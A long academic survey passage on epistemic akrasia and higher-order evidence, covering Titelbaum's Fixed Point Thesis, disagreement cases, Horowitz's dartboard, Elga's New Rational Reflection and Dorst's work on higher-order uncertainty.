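Grajner and Schmidt's argument, if it works, applies here too. If believing something on the basis of evidence involves believing that the evidence supports it, a person who holds a belief on that basis while suspending judgment about whether the evidence supports it has conflicting attitudes to the same question.

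This doesn't mean that people must judge every belief they hold to be rational. A child can rationally believe that it is snowing without having considered whether her evidence supports this, and if every belief required another belief about its rationality, people would need infinitely many beliefs. The argument applies only to someone who has considered the question and found no answer. It doesn't apply to someone who is fairly confident, but not certain, that her belief is rational. A juror who is 0.95 confident of a defendant's guilt, and 0.9 confident that the evidence supports this, need not think that the evidence is misleading.

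Extending the ban on akrasia in this way also makes it harder to defend. Evidence that a belief is irrational is fairly rare, but evidence that leaves its rationality in doubt is common, since tiredness, an equally well-informed opponent or a bad record on similar questions can all provide it. If a person must either settle such doubts in her favour or give up the belief, any misleading reason for doubt that she can't answer will force her to abandon a belief that her other evidence supports. Someone who also bans holding a belief while suspending judgement about its rationality must therefore answer Lasonen-Aarnio's arguments against unlimited defeat for ordinary doubts as well as for warnings as strong as the one Alex gives Sam.

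## Titelbaum's argument that mistakes about rationality are irrational

Some philosophers defend the ban on akrasia by claiming that self-doubt defeats first-order beliefs, and Lasonen-Aarnio's arguments threaten their position. Titelbaum takes the opposite approach. He argues that if akrasia is irrational, no evidence can make it rational to hold a false belief about what rationality requires. So someone who has judged her evidence correctly may keep her belief whatever she hears about her reasoning, because misleading criticism never makes it rational for her to conclude that she went wrong.

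Titelbaum's slogan is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". Most other false beliefs can be rational. For example, a juror with misleading evidence can rationally believe that an innocent defendant is guilty. But Titelbaum holds that if the evidence requires the juror to believe the defendant is guilty, she can't rationally believe that it requires her to believe the defendant is innocent.

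### Three principles

Titelbaum uses "overall state" for all the beliefs, intentions and similar attitudes that a person has at one time. Her "situation" is whatever determines which overall states are rational for her. For beliefs, an evidentialist would say that this is just her evidence. A situation permits an overall state if someone in that situation could be in that state without any rational flaw. It permits an attitude if at least one flawless state contains it, requires an attitude if every flawless state contains it, and forbids an attitude if none does. His three principles are then:

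- The Akratic Principle: no situation permits an overall state that contains both an attitude and the belief that this same situation forbids it.
- The Special Case Thesis: no situation requires an attitude while permitting the belief that it forbids that attitude.
- The Fixed Point Thesis: no situation permits an a priori false belief about which overall states any situation permits.

The Akratic Principle is a wide-scope enkratic requirement, so it rules out only a combination of attitudes, whereas the Special Case Thesis rules out a single belief. The Fixed Point Thesis is much broader because it covers every kind of mistake about what rationality permits, including mistakes about situations the person isn't in.

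A claim is a priori false if someone could know by reflection alone that it is false. Titelbaum needs this restriction because an innocent factual mistake can lead to a false belief about rationality. Suppose Frank writes a sentence on a napkin, and a friend is misled into believing that it states a requirement of rationality. Her belief is false, but she may have made no rational error. People can also be wrong about their own situations, for example because they have forgotten what they used to believe.

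Titelbaum compares the requirements of rationality to a mathematical function whose input is a full description of a situation and whose output is the set of overall states the situation permits. According to the Fixed Point Thesis, mistakes about the function are irrational, but mistakes about which situation one is in need not be. Similarly, a man who pays too much tax because he misremembers his income needn't have misread the tax table. Cases in which someone can't tell what her evidence is are therefore not counterexamples to the thesis.

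### No Way Out

Titelbaum derives the Special Case Thesis from the Akratic Principle in a short argument that he calls No Way Out:

1. Suppose, contrary to the Special Case Thesis, that a situation requires an attitude A and also permits the belief that it forbids A.
2. Since the situation permits this belief, at least one flawless state contains it.
3. Since the situation requires A, every flawless state contains A.
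4. So at least one flawless state contains both A and the belief that the situation forbids A.
5. The Akratic Principle rules this out, so the supposition is false.

Lasonen-Aarnio reached a similar result using axiom K, so one can resist her version by rejecting K. Titelbaum's version doesn't need the axiom, because he defines "requires" as "every flawless state contains". His version also holds in rational dilemmas, where no overall state is permitted.

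A principle about how attitudes fit together can restrict what anyone may believe about one particular claim. Titelbaum points out that this happens in logic. You should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. For example, it would be odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win this year's World Series than that they will play in it. In classical logic, every claim entails every logical truth, so this rule requires you to be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else.

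One could object that the Special Case Thesis asks too much of people, since they may be unable to see what their situation requires. Titelbaum replies that the objection applies to the original requirement to have the attitude A. If a situation requires only attitudes whose connection to it is obvious enough, then whenever it requires A, the person is in a position to see that it does.

The Special Case Thesis doesn't by itself favour the steadfast view. Suppose Sam's file supports Lucy's guilt, but Alex's warning means it is no longer rational for Sam to believe she is guilty. Sam may then believe that his situation forbids him to think her guilty, because it does. To show that Sam should ignore the warning, Titelbaum has to extend the thesis to other kinds of mistake and to other situations.

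The opposite mistake is believing that a situation requires an attitude that it forbids. Titelbaum argues that any reasonable theory that allowed this mistake would also allow the one that the Special Case Thesis excludes. Skipper, in *Reconciling Enkrasia and Higher-Order Defeat*, gets the same result more directly by formulating the ban on akrasia so that it also forbids lacking an attitude that you believe your situation requires. The No Way Out argument then works for both mistakes.

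Neither argument covers milder mistakes. Suppose a juror's evidence requires her to believe that the defendant is guilty. She believes it, but wrongly thinks that suspending judgment would have been just as rational. She isn't akratic, so the Akratic Principle gives no reason to call her irrational. Titelbaum suggests that if some evidence could make a mild mistake rational, enough evidence of the same kind could make an extreme one rational too. But someone who thinks that extreme mistakes are irrational only because they clash with the person's other attitudes can reject this, since the juror's mistake doesn't clash with her other attitudes.

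### Rules that undermine one another

Titelbaum's Self-Undermining argument is meant to show why even a good teacher or a trustworthy expert can't make it rational to believe something false about rationality, though many people will feel that they could. It starts from a rule, Testimony, on which anyone who receives testimony that something is so is rationally permitted and required to believe it. Suppose someone receives testimony for the claim *t*, that rationality forbids people to believe anything they receive testimony for. By the Testimony rule, she may believe *t*. But she got *t* from testimony, so if *t* is true, rationality forbids her to believe it. She now believes both *t* and that her situation forbids this belief. The Akratic Principle rules out this state, so Testimony can't be a correct rule.

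An obvious response is that people should believe only authorities, and that nobody who asserts *t* is an authority. But a source must count as an authority for some independent reason, such as a record of being right, and a source with an excellent record could still assert *t*. If she should stop trusting the source just because it asserted *t*, the real rule is to believe authorities unless they say things like *t*.

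We could make this exception explicit by saying that people should believe testimony unless it contradicts the testimony rule itself. Philosophers have defended such exceptions, though this one may look like a trick. Adam Elga, for example, recommended compromising with equally competent people who disagree with you, and then found that many equally competent people disagreed with it. He replied that the recommendation applies to everything except itself.

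Titelbaum argues that exceptions of this kind aren't enough, because rules that don't undermine themselves can still undermine one another. He adds a rule about perception and a rule about believing what follows from one's beliefs, each with an exception for claims that contradict that rule. A woman sees that she has hands, and an authority tells her that either *t* is true or she has no hands. Then:

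1. The testimony rule allows her to believe "either *t* is true or I have no hands", because this doesn't contradict the testimony rule.
2. The perception rule requires her to believe that she has hands.
3. Together these beliefs entail *t*. The rule about consequences requires her to believe *t*, because *t* contradicts the testimony rule but not the rule about consequences.
4. According to *t*, rationality forbids her to believe what she learned from testimony, including the claim in step 1.
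5. So she believes something that she also believes her situation forbids.

Titelbaum concludes that every rule, including those about testimony, perception and inference, needs a broader exception for a priori truths about what rationality requires. For example, people should believe testimony unless it contradicts such a truth. No rule can then make it rational to believe an a priori falsehood about rationality. A piece of evidence may still give some support to such a falsehood, but a person's total evidence never supports it.

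This solution has an odd result in the woman's case. She should still believe that either *t* is true or she has no hands, since this doesn't contradict any a priori truth, and she should still believe that she has hands. But she may not infer *t*, so she would believe both premises of an obviously valid argument while having to reject its conclusion. It would be more sensible for her to distrust the authority, since she can see that she has hands and, if Titelbaum is right, can tell by reflection that *t* is false. His simplified rules don't allow for this, but a more realistic testimony rule could.

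A more serious problem is that a narrower exception would also prevent akrasia. People could believe testimony unless it contradicts an a priori truth about what their current situation requires. The woman still couldn't infer *t*, because *t* is false of the situation she is in. But people could rationally hold false beliefs about what other situations require, such as the one they were in yesterday. Titelbaum calls the rule "egregiously ad hoc". He thinks that whatever explains why people can't be rationally mistaken about what their own situation requires will apply to every situation.

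Titelbaum thinks the most obvious explanation is that everyone has a priori justification for the truth about what rationality requires of them, and that no empirical evidence can outweigh it. People get this justification by reflecting on their situation. They could reflect on any other situation in the same way, because being in a situation doesn't give someone special insight into what it requires.

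The weakest step in the derivation of the full thesis is the move from a person's current situation to all situations. The Akratic Principle concerns only what people believe about the situations they are in, so it can't establish anything about other situations by itself. Titelbaum has to show that the best explanation of the special case also covers the general one, but he says only that every plausible explanation he has been able to think of does so. If there is a good explanation that applies only to a person's current situation, this step fails.

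### Jane and the logic teacher

Titelbaum uses the example of Jane to separate three views about misleading evidence of this kind. Jane believes that it isn't the case that either *p* is false or *q* is false, and she believes that *q* is false. If *p* is "Ann is at home" and *q* is "Bob is at home", she believes that neither of them is out and that Bob is out. The inconsistency is obvious enough to count as a rational mistake, but not so obvious that we would suspect her of using "or" in an unusual sense. A persuasive but misguided logic teacher has taught her that this pair of beliefs is rational.

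On the top-down view, her education can make it rational for her to believe that the pair is acceptable, and this makes the pair itself acceptable. On the bottom-up view, which Titelbaum holds, the pair and her belief that it is acceptable are both irrational, whatever she has been taught. On the mismatch view, his name for level-splitting, the pair is still irrational, but her education can make it rational for her to believe that it is acceptable.

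The mismatch view conflicts with the Akratic Principle. In Titelbaum's version of the story, Jane believes that anyone who holds her first belief must also believe that *q* is false. To satisfy the mismatch view fully, she would have to keep this opinion, because she learned it from a good source, but switch from believing that *q* is false to believing that it is true. She would then hold a combination of beliefs that she thinks rationality forbids.

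The top-down view is harder for Titelbaum to refute. If the teacher's testimony makes the pair of beliefs acceptable, Jane is right to think so, and she violates neither the Akratic Principle nor the Special Case Thesis. Titelbaum replies by supposing that Jane already had the two inconsistent beliefs before she met the teacher. The teacher will tell her that they were acceptable all along, not that they became rational when she heard him approve of them. If it is rational for her to believe him, she has a rational false belief about her earlier situation, which the Fixed Point Thesis forbids. Titelbaum's case against the top-down view therefore depends on the step from a person's current situation to other situations.

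### Greg, Ben and a thousand mathematicians

Titelbaum's argument about disagreement depends mainly on the same step. Greg and Ben are equally good at judging evidence, and both know it. They do the same calculation from the same figures, which entail a certain answer. Greg gets this answer, but Ben makes a mistake and concludes that it is wrong. They then compare results. On the Split the Difference view, Greg should now suspend judgment. On the Right Reasons view, which Titelbaum defends, Greg would make a mistake of rationality if he gave up his answer.

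The best objection to Right Reasons is that Greg should surely change his mind if enough experts disagree with him. Suppose he gets such calculations right 90% of the time and a mathematician gets them right 99% of the time. Someone who knew only these success rates, that the two disagreed, and that their errors were independent would think the mathematician eleven times as likely as Greg to be right (0.99 × 0.1 against 0.9 × 0.01). If a thousand mathematicians disagreed with Greg, it looks absurd for him to keep his answer. And if a thousand experts should make him much less confident, one equal should presumably make him a little less confident.

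Titelbaum turns this objection into an argument for Right Reasons:

1. Suppose that disagreement with one equal should make Greg less confident in his answer.
2. Then disagreement with enough experts should make him suspend judgment, and disagreement with still more should make him believe that his answer is wrong.
3. The experts would persuade him by telling him that the figures entail that his answer is wrong, so he should have rejected it all along.
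4. So it could be rational for him to believe that the figures always required him to reject his answer.
5. In fact, they required him to accept it, so the Fixed Point Thesis forbids this belief.
6. So disagreement with one equal shouldn't make him less confident.

If the argument works, someone who judged the evidence correctly shouldn't change his mind, however many people disagree with him. But the false belief in step 4 is about Greg's situation before he spoke to anyone, and when he believes it, he has the experts' testimony as well as the figures. The Special Case Thesis doesn't forbid this belief, so someone who rejects the full Fixed Point Thesis can accept the ban on akrasia and still agree with the thousand mathematicians.

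A common complaint about Right Reasons is that Greg can't tell whether he or Ben is the one who got it right. Titelbaum replies that the view is conditional. It specifies what people should do if they judged the evidence correctly, and other rules determine whether they did. Similarly, it is no objection to the rule "if you ought to do something, you ought to take the necessary steps" that it doesn't specify what you ought to do. He adds that if the entailment was obvious enough for Greg to see before he met Ben, it still is. These replies answer the complaint that the view gives no guidance, but Greg still seems dogmatic, since he would keep his answer even if a thousand experts disagreed, without being able to point to anything they had missed.

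Titelbaum admits that this feels "preposterous", but he thinks the feeling is an overgeneralisation. Testimony usually makes it rational to believe what you are told, so we assume that it does here too. He finds the Akratic Principle much harder to give up, because he thinks it is part of the concept of rationality that you shouldn't have attitudes you consider irrational. He also thinks that defenders of Split the Difference need the principle to object if Greg agrees with the experts about what he ought to believe but goes on believing his own answer.

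Titelbaum offers two concessions to people who still feel that Greg should listen to the experts. First, their testimony might reduce Greg's justification for his answer, though never enough to support the opposite one. This fits poorly with the conclusion that Greg shouldn't become any less confident, because people with less justification for a claim should usually be less sure of it. Second, Greg may be in a rational dilemma, where ignoring the experts and agreeing with them are both mistakes. The Fixed Point Thesis would survive, since it would still be irrational for Greg to hold a false belief about what the figures required. But Right Reasons would then be much less favorable to Greg, because keeping his answer would be irrational too.

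### Can people be rationally mistaken about rationality?

Claire Field rejects the Fixed Point Thesis. She argues that beliefs about rationality, like beliefs about anything else, can be rational and still false. Disagreement among philosophers makes this plausible. Evidentialists and reliabilists disagree about what makes a belief rational, and at most one side is right. If their dispute is a priori, the Fixed Point Thesis implies that anyone who is wrong about it is irrational, however carefully they have studied the arguments. Similarly, if Titelbaum is right, then Field, Weatherson and Lasonen-Aarnio are irrational to disagree with him, but if they are right, his mistake may be rational.

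Titelbaum could reply that rationality requires people to be right only about matters that are obvious enough, and he leaves room for such a restriction. But the more he restricts the thesis, the less it helps him, because the questions on which people get misleading evidence about their own reasoning often don't have obvious answers. Examples are whether an unfamiliar argument is good and whether a complicated body of evidence supports a conclusion.

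Greco (2014), in *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia*, agrees that there is a puzzle here. Akrasia seems obviously irrational. But if it always is, then nobody can have a justified false belief about what she ought to believe, although justified false beliefs seem possible on every other subject. Greco still concludes that akrasia is always irrational. He thinks the puzzle disappears once we understand what kind of psychological state akrasia is, and his explanation relies on some unorthodox views about the nature of epistemological judgment. Such views might help if, for example, judging a belief irrational were more like rejecting it than describing it, because the ban on akrasia then wouldn't have to rule out any justified false description. But people who think that "my evidence doesn't support this" is an ordinary description of one's evidence would still have the puzzle.

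Skipper thinks that much of the puzzle comes from misunderstanding the ban. In his example, Mary rationally and without bias believes that her son Peter is a brilliant pianist. She then reads a study showing that most parents overestimate their children's talents. Skipper assumes, as opponents of the steadfast view do, that it is now irrational for her to go on believing that Peter is brilliant. After reading the study, it is rational for her to believe that her situation before she read it forbade her to think Peter brilliant. This is false, and it would have been akratic and irrational for her to believe it before she read the study. But her situation has changed and now does forbid her to think that Peter is brilliant, so she never has a false belief about what her current situation requires.

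According to Skipper, the ban on akrasia implies only that nobody can rationally get a claim about rationality wrong while she is in the situation it describes. It doesn't imply that there are claims about rationality that nobody can ever rationally get wrong. This answers Greco's puzzle as he states it, since justified false beliefs about what one ought to have believed remain possible.

Skipper then distinguishes two things Titelbaum might want his opponents to explain. The first is why people can't *acquire* misleading justification for beliefs about their current situation, when they can acquire it for beliefs about other situations. Skipper replies that they can acquire it in both cases. Mary did so when she read the study, which put her in a new situation. The second is why people can't *have* such justification for beliefs about their current situation. Skipper replies that anyone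 who accepts the ban on akrasia, including Titelbaum, must already accept that they can't. Titelbaum's opponents need only explain how people can have misleading justification for beliefs about other situations, and cases like Mary's show how.

The reply about acquiring justification is convincing. The reply about having it is too quick, because Titelbaum wanted to know what makes the current situation special, and the reply says only that the ban on akrasia implies that it is. Skipper's opponents of steadfastness can give a better answer. On their view, strong evidence that a belief is irrational makes it irrational, so having such evidence tends to make it true that the belief is irrational in one's current situation. It can't do this for past situations. Similarly, a letter that reads "you have had post today" can't mislead anyone on the day it arrives, although a letter about yesterday's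 post might be wrong. This gives the explanation Titelbaum said he couldn't find, without giving anyone special insight into her own situation.

However, the explanation works only if strong evidence that a belief is irrational always makes it irrational, even when the evidence is about the rules of defeat themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a man who accepts a principle of higher-order defeat and then gets good evidence against both that principle and some other belief. The principle requires him to become less confident of both. But if he gives up the principle, he no longer has a reason to doubt the other belief, or to have given up the principle. Christensen thinks the man should keep following the principle while rationally doubting it, but this makes him akratic. Elga's exemption avoids akrasia, but it treats at least one truth about rationality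 as immune to contrary evidence, which is what Titelbaum says about all such truths.

Skipper's argument therefore shows that one can accept both the ban on akrasia and ordinary cases of defeat, including Mary's, without being arbitrary, but not that one can do so without any fixed point. Anyone who accepts both will probably have to treat some basic rules as immune to doubt, but far fewer than Titelbaum does, and not so many that Greg must ignore a thousand mathematicians.

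### Misleading or superfluous

In *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*, Tal defends the steadfast view with an argument that doesn't initially rely on the ban on akrasia. Suppose you learn something that suggests one of your beliefs is irrational. If the belief is rational, the information is misleading about your evidence. If the belief is irrational, your original evidence already required you to change it, so the information is superfluous. You may not know which is true, but you know that one of them is. Tal concludes that information of this kind never requires you to revise the belief it casts doubt on.

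He compares this with a traveller who has a moral duty to do her best to reach Rome. She has directions that she knows are accurate and can easily follow. Someone offers to swap them for another set, which will either be accurate and quicker or lead somewhere else. She would be wrong to swap. Tal thinks your original evidence is like the accurate directions, and information about your own reasoning is like the replacement.

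The traveller can easily follow her directions, though, whereas people often can't tell what their evidence supports. Tal accepts this, and agrees that taking such information into account often improves your chances of believing what your evidence supports. But he thinks this makes it prudent, not rationally required. A good night's sleep improves your chances too, but nobody thinks rationality requires one. In another example, psychologists tell a man that he is terrible at assessing evidence and slightly more likely to reach the attitude it supports by following his hunches. Tal thinks it would still be irrational for him to base his beliefs on hunches.

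The example doesn't clearly support Titelbaum. If the psychologists have shown that the man's hunches are a fairly good sign of what his evidence supports, his having a hunch is itself evidence, like the reading on an imperfect thermometer. It would be irrational for him to follow a hunch just because he feels it, but it isn't obviously irrational for him to rely on his hunches because of their known record.

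Aisha's case raises a deeper problem for Tal. His argument is about what her original evidence supports, but she wants to know whether she has enough fuel. What she knows about pilots at her altitude is relevant to that question. It is also true, and she hadn't already learned it from her dials and maps. Tal can reply that her instrument readings still entail that she has enough fuel, but his opponents think that self-doubt is an exception to the rule that people should believe what their evidence entails.

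Tal's conclusion also seems to lead to akrasia. If Alex's warning doesn't affect what Sam should believe about Lucy, but does give him reason to think that his belief about her is irrational, then Sam should split levels. People who accept akratic belief can combine it with Tal's argument and stop there. Tal instead suggests, following Titelbaum, that the warning shouldn't affect either belief. He argues as follows:

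1. If akrasia is irrational, you can't rationally have an attitude while believing that it is irrational.
2. Nor can you rationally have it while suspending judgment about whether it is rational.
3. So if an attitude is rational for you, you have enough justification to believe that it is.
4. Your justification on this question therefore always supports the truth, and information that might be misleading can only get in the way.

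Tal compares this to knowing which of two negative numbers is greater. You have conclusive justification for the right answer, so a friend's testimony can't outweigh it, even if minus signs often confuse you and your friend is very reliable. This is plausible for −3 and −5, but much less so for the product of two twenty-digit numbers, where anyone sensible would trust a calculator over her own working.

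The reply that helped Skipper also applies to the fourth step. Suppose Alex's warning makes it irrational for Sam to remain confident about Lucy. Sam's justification would still support the truth about which attitudes are rational for him, but it would do so because it includes the warning. So a person may not be able to set aside part of his justification on this question, even if the whole of it always supports the truth. Tal can't assume that Sam's attitude to Lucy's guilt is still rational after the warning, because his opponents deny this.

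### Ideal and imperfect thinkers

Declan Smithies goes further than Titelbaum, who allows that a rational person might be unsure which situation she is in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smithies holds that ideal rationality requires a kind of omniscience about rationality, which includes knowing both what the requirements are and which of them apply to you at any time. On his view, even the uncertainty Titelbaum allows falls short of the ideal, and in an important sense nobody can get misleading higher-order evidence.

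Few people come close to this ideal, and Smithies has a separate account of rationality for those who don't. On that account, imperfect thinkers may do best to be akratic. The best option for someone who can't reach an ideal may look quite unlike the ideal. A perfect climber might go straight up a cliff, but a climber with a sprained wrist should probably walk round it. Similarly, a perfect thinker would never be akratic, but someone who can't be certain what her evidence supports might do better to tolerate conflict between her beliefs than to force them into agreement.

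This makes Smithies's ban on akrasia easier to accept, but also much less useful for criticising real people. To show that someone like Aisha is doing badly because she is akratic, one would have to show that a person with her limits could have had a better combination of beliefs. Titelbaum also sees that a theory of rationality might need a second standard for people who can't avoid every mistake. He points out that if this standard forbade people to have attitudes they believe violate it, his argument would apply again, and nobody could be rationally mistaken about the second standard either.

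## Cases where your credence should differ from your estimate of the rational credence

Titelbaum and Smithies think that a fully rational person is never akratic. Horowitz allows exceptions, although the case of the tired detective Sam isn't one of them. In her main exception, you should be fairly sure that a claim is true and also think that your evidence probably makes it unlikely. Some philosophers have replied that there are many more exceptions, and others that there are none.

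### A dart and its four neighbours

You throw a dart at a large blank board. It can land only on grid points an inch apart, because the board is magnetic only there. When you look at the dart, you might mistake its position for one of the points directly above, below, left or right of it, but you can rule out every point further away. You know this about your eyesight. The dart lands on the point (3, 3).

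Your evidence leaves five points open, and we can suppose it makes them equally likely, at 0.2 each. Let Ring be the claim that the dart landed on one of the four neighbours of (3, 3), which are (3, 2), (2, 3), (4, 3) and (3, 4). Your credence in Ring should be 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

But you can't be sure that your evidence supports 0.8, because that depends on where the dart landed. If it landed on (3, 2), your evidence would leave open (3, 2), (3, 1), (2, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 3). Only (3, 2) is in the ring, so your evidence would support a credence of 0.2 in Ring. The same is true of the other three neighbours. You are 0.8 confident that the dart is on one of the four, so your estimate of the supported credence is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. You should also be 0.8 confident that Ring is true but your evidence makes it unlikely.

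You could infer from your credence of 0.8 in Ring that the dart is on (3, 3) only if you knew that 0.8 was the rational credence. Someone whose dart was on (3, 2) could also have a credence of 0.8 in Ring, because she had slightly misjudged what she saw.

Horowitz based the example on Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock, whose minute hand jumps from minute to minute and is hard to read exactly at a glance. What a viewer should believe about the time depends on where the hand really is, so she can't be sure what she should believe.

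Horowitz thinks akrasia is rational here because your evidence about Ring is falsity-guiding. Evidence is usually what she calls truth-guiding, meaning that the claims it strongly supports are mostly true. The evidence in a detective's file, for example, usually supports the right suspect. But your evidence supports high confidence in Ring at only one of the five open points, (3, 3), where Ring is false. It supports low confidence at the other four, where Ring is true. So if you think Ring is probably true, you should also think that your evidence probably supports low confidence in it.

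Hawthorne and colleagues point out that this holds only for the five points your evidence leaves open. If the dart had landed far away, your evidence would have correctly ruled Ring out. Horowitz can answer that you could still have foreseen the problem before throwing. Wherever the dart landed, your evidence would strongly support the false claim that it was on one of the neighbouring points.

### Rational Reflection

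The dartboard is a counterexample to Rational Reflection. With Cr for your credence, Pr for the rational credence and a vertical bar for "given that", the rule is

Cr(A | Pr(A) = *n*) = *n*.

*The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga 2013) explains the appeal of Rational Reflection with the example of Joe. Joe is certain that he should be 99% confident of rain, and he can cite the storm clouds and low pressure that support this. But his credence in rain is only 1%, so when someone asks whether it will rain, he says no. Joe is plainly unreasonable. It seems natural to extend this verdict to people who are less certain what their credence should be, as Rational Reflection does.

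Rational Reflection fails badly for Ring. Given that the rational credence in Ring is 0.2, the dart must be on one of the four neighbours, so your credence in Ring should be 1. Given that the rational credence is 0.8, the dart must be on (3, 3), so your credence should be 0. Rational Reflection also implies that your credence should equal your estimate, which is 0.32. For your credence in Ring to be 0.32, you would have to be 0.68 confident that the dart is on (3, 3), even though you see nothing that favours that point over its neighbours.

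Elga notes that a person in this kind of situation must think that her credence is definitely not too low and probably too high, which usually looks irrational. In his example, Pangloss is 99% confident that the next Middle East peace talks will succeed, but thinks he is often irrationally overconfident of good outcomes and never underconfident. Pangloss should become less confident, because discovering that he was too optimistic would be evidence against success. But if you discovered that 0.8 was too high a credence in Ring, you would know that the dart was on one of the four neighbours, and therefore that Ring was true.

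The problem isn't confined to eyesight. Elga describes Bill, a perfectly rational pilot. Ground control warns him that there is a 99% chance that his air will soon be short of oxygen, and that if this happens his credences will become slightly irrational, although everything will still seem fine to him. Bill is lucky and his air stays normal. Before anyone tells him so, he should surely doubt that his credences are perfectly rational. Elga calls this kind of doubt modesty, and he proves that it conflicts with Rational Reflection:

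1. Let P′ be any full set of credences that Bill thinks might be the ideal one for him.
2. Rational Reflection requires that, given that P′ is ideal, he should have the credence in any claim that P′ assigns to it.
3. Take the claim "P′ is ideal". Given that P′ is ideal, his credence in this claim must be 1.
4. So P′ must itself assign credence 1 to the claim that P′ is ideal.
5. The same is true of every set of credences that he thinks might be ideal, so he must be certain that rationality requires him to be certain which credences are ideal.

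If Bill followed the rule, he could not think it rational to have the doubt that ground control's warning gives him.

### New Rational Reflection

Elga keeps the idea that we should treat rationality as an expert, but he changes how we should defer to it. He asks us to imagine a panel of purported experts, one of whom, Sherlock, might be the true expert. Suppose you want to know whether it will rain, and you assume that Sherlock is the true expert and that many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow. Since Sherlock may not know about the umbrellas, you should adopt the credence in rain that he would have if he did. He may also not know that he is the true expert. So even if you assume nothing about umbrellas, you should adopt the credence he would have if he learned that he was.

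This gives New Rational Reflection:

Cr(A | Pr is ideal) = Pr(A | Pr is ideal).

The table shows the two rules applied to Ring.

| Where the dart is | Your credence that it is there | Credence in Ring that your evidence would support | The same, given that these credences are ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each of the four neighbours | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by your credences | | 0.32 | 0.8 |

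The numbers in the last column differ from those beside them because each position makes a different set of credences ideal, so if you learn which set is ideal, you learn where the dart is. Your credence should be the average of the last column, 4 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Joe is still irrational under the new rule, because someone who is certain which credences are ideal must adopt them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lasonen-Aarnio objects that even New Rational Reflection presupposes too much self-knowledge, and she rejects every general rule of this kind, at least as part of a theory of what evidence supports. To see how self-knowledge can matter, suppose a traveller's train will leave from platform A, B or C. It will in fact leave from A, and her evidence rules out only C. If it were leaving from B or C, her evidence would rule out only A. She therefore has evidence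 against C but can't tell that she has it. Now she supposes that the ideal credences are the ones suited to B and C, which are 0.5 for each. New Rational Reflection requires her to be 0.5 confident of C on that supposition, but she should be certain of B, because her evidence has already ruled out C.

Christensen, by contrast, objects that the new rule is still too deferential. It tells people to defer partly to any theory of rationality that they think might be right, even if they think that rationality on that theory has little to do with truth. Suppose a patient knows that 30% of people with her illness recover. She also has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which sick people ought rationally to be optimistic. On this theory, her ideal credence in recovery is 0.9, whether or not she knows that the theory is true. The new rule would raise her credence to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. But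 a theory about what it is rational to believe gives her no information about her illness, so she should stay at 0.3. If that is right, she too should be akratic, because her estimate of the rational credence is 0.36.

The patient and dartboard cases both fit Christensen's view that akratic belief is acceptable when a person has good reason to expect rationality and accuracy to diverge. Sam has no such reason, since he thinks files like his usually identify the thief.

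### Why doubt about rationality leads to akrasia

Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues that rational akrasia is much more widespread than odd cases like the dartboard. He argues that if it can be rational to be uncertain which credences are rational, then akrasia can be rational too. He uses himself as an example of this uncertainty. When he writes a paper he is confident of its thesis, but he has often found later that his arguments were worse than he thought. So he leaves open that he shouldn't be confident of the thesis of his current paper either.

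Dorst first explains when a person's credence fits her doubts about whether it is rational. He imagines a bar marked from 0 to 1, with a weight at each credence she thinks might be rational, heavier where she thinks it more likely. The weights above her credence pull it up and those below pull it down, and the pulls balance at the weighted average, which is her estimate of the rational credence. Dorst therefore counts her as akratic if her credence differs from this estimate.

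In Dorst's simplest example, you and Selena have the same evidence, and one of you has rational credences. Selena is 0.9 confident that she is the rational one, while you are 0.5 confident that she is. Suppose you are the rational one. The rational credence that Selena is rational is 0.9 if she is and 0.5 if you are, so your estimate of it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. That is higher than your credence of 0.5, even though your credence is rational. Dorst compares the advice to match your estimate to aiming at a moving target. If you moved up to 0.7, your estimate would rise to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

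He then relies on Dov Samet's 1997 result that if you are certain that the rational credence always equals the rational estimate of it, you must also be certain that you ought to have no doubts about which credences are rational. Elga proves the same conclusion in a different way.

The argument therefore depends on whether such doubts can be rational. Dorst defends them with the example of two judges. You and Judy have heard the same case and have the same standards, and neither of you has any way of getting at the truth except through the evidence. You then learn that she is less confident than you are that the defendant is liable. He argues:

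1. Suppose you are certain what credence the evidence supports.
2. Judy has the same evidence, so you are also certain what credence she should have.
3. Her actual credence can then tell you only whether she judged the evidence well, and nothing about the defendant.
4. So you should ignore her opinion.
5. But you shouldn't ignore it, so you shouldn't be certain what credence the evidence supports.

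Titelbaum would reject the last step, as he does for Greg and the thousand mathematicians. But people who think Greg should listen to the mathematicians need to explain why, and Dorst has a good explanation, which is that their testimony is evidence about what Greg's evidence supports.

Dorst's result shows that a rational person's credence can differ, perhaps only slightly, from her estimate of the rational credence. As Dorst acknowledges, it doesn't show that she can rationally believe a claim while believing outright that she shouldn't. Lasonen-Aarnio's example of someone who thinks that the rational credence is 0.89 or 0.99 has already shown that the requirement to match one's estimate can conflict with the ban on outright akratic belief. So a defender of the ban on akrasia could give up the matching requirement and still hold that outright akratic belief is irrational.

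She would then need a rule that permits small mismatches and forbids large ones. New Rational Reflection permits some large ones too. Dorst imagines two sycophants, Sybil and Phan, each 0.9 confident that the other is the rational one. If Sybil's credences are rational, she should be 0.9 confident that Phan is rational, and also 0.9 confident that she ought to be 0.9 confident that he isn't. This is extreme akrasia, but it satisfies New Rational Reflection because the two would agree about everything if they learned which of them was rational.

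Simple Trust, one of the weaker rules Dorst considers, looks more promising. It requires your credence in a claim to be at least *t*, given that the rational credence in it is at least *t*. Your attitude to Selena satisfies this rule, because given that the rational credence that she is the rational one is at least 0.9, she is the rational one. Sybil's attitude to Phan violates it, because given that the rational credence that Phan is the rational one is at least 0.9, Sybil is the rational one, so her credence that Phan is should be 0.

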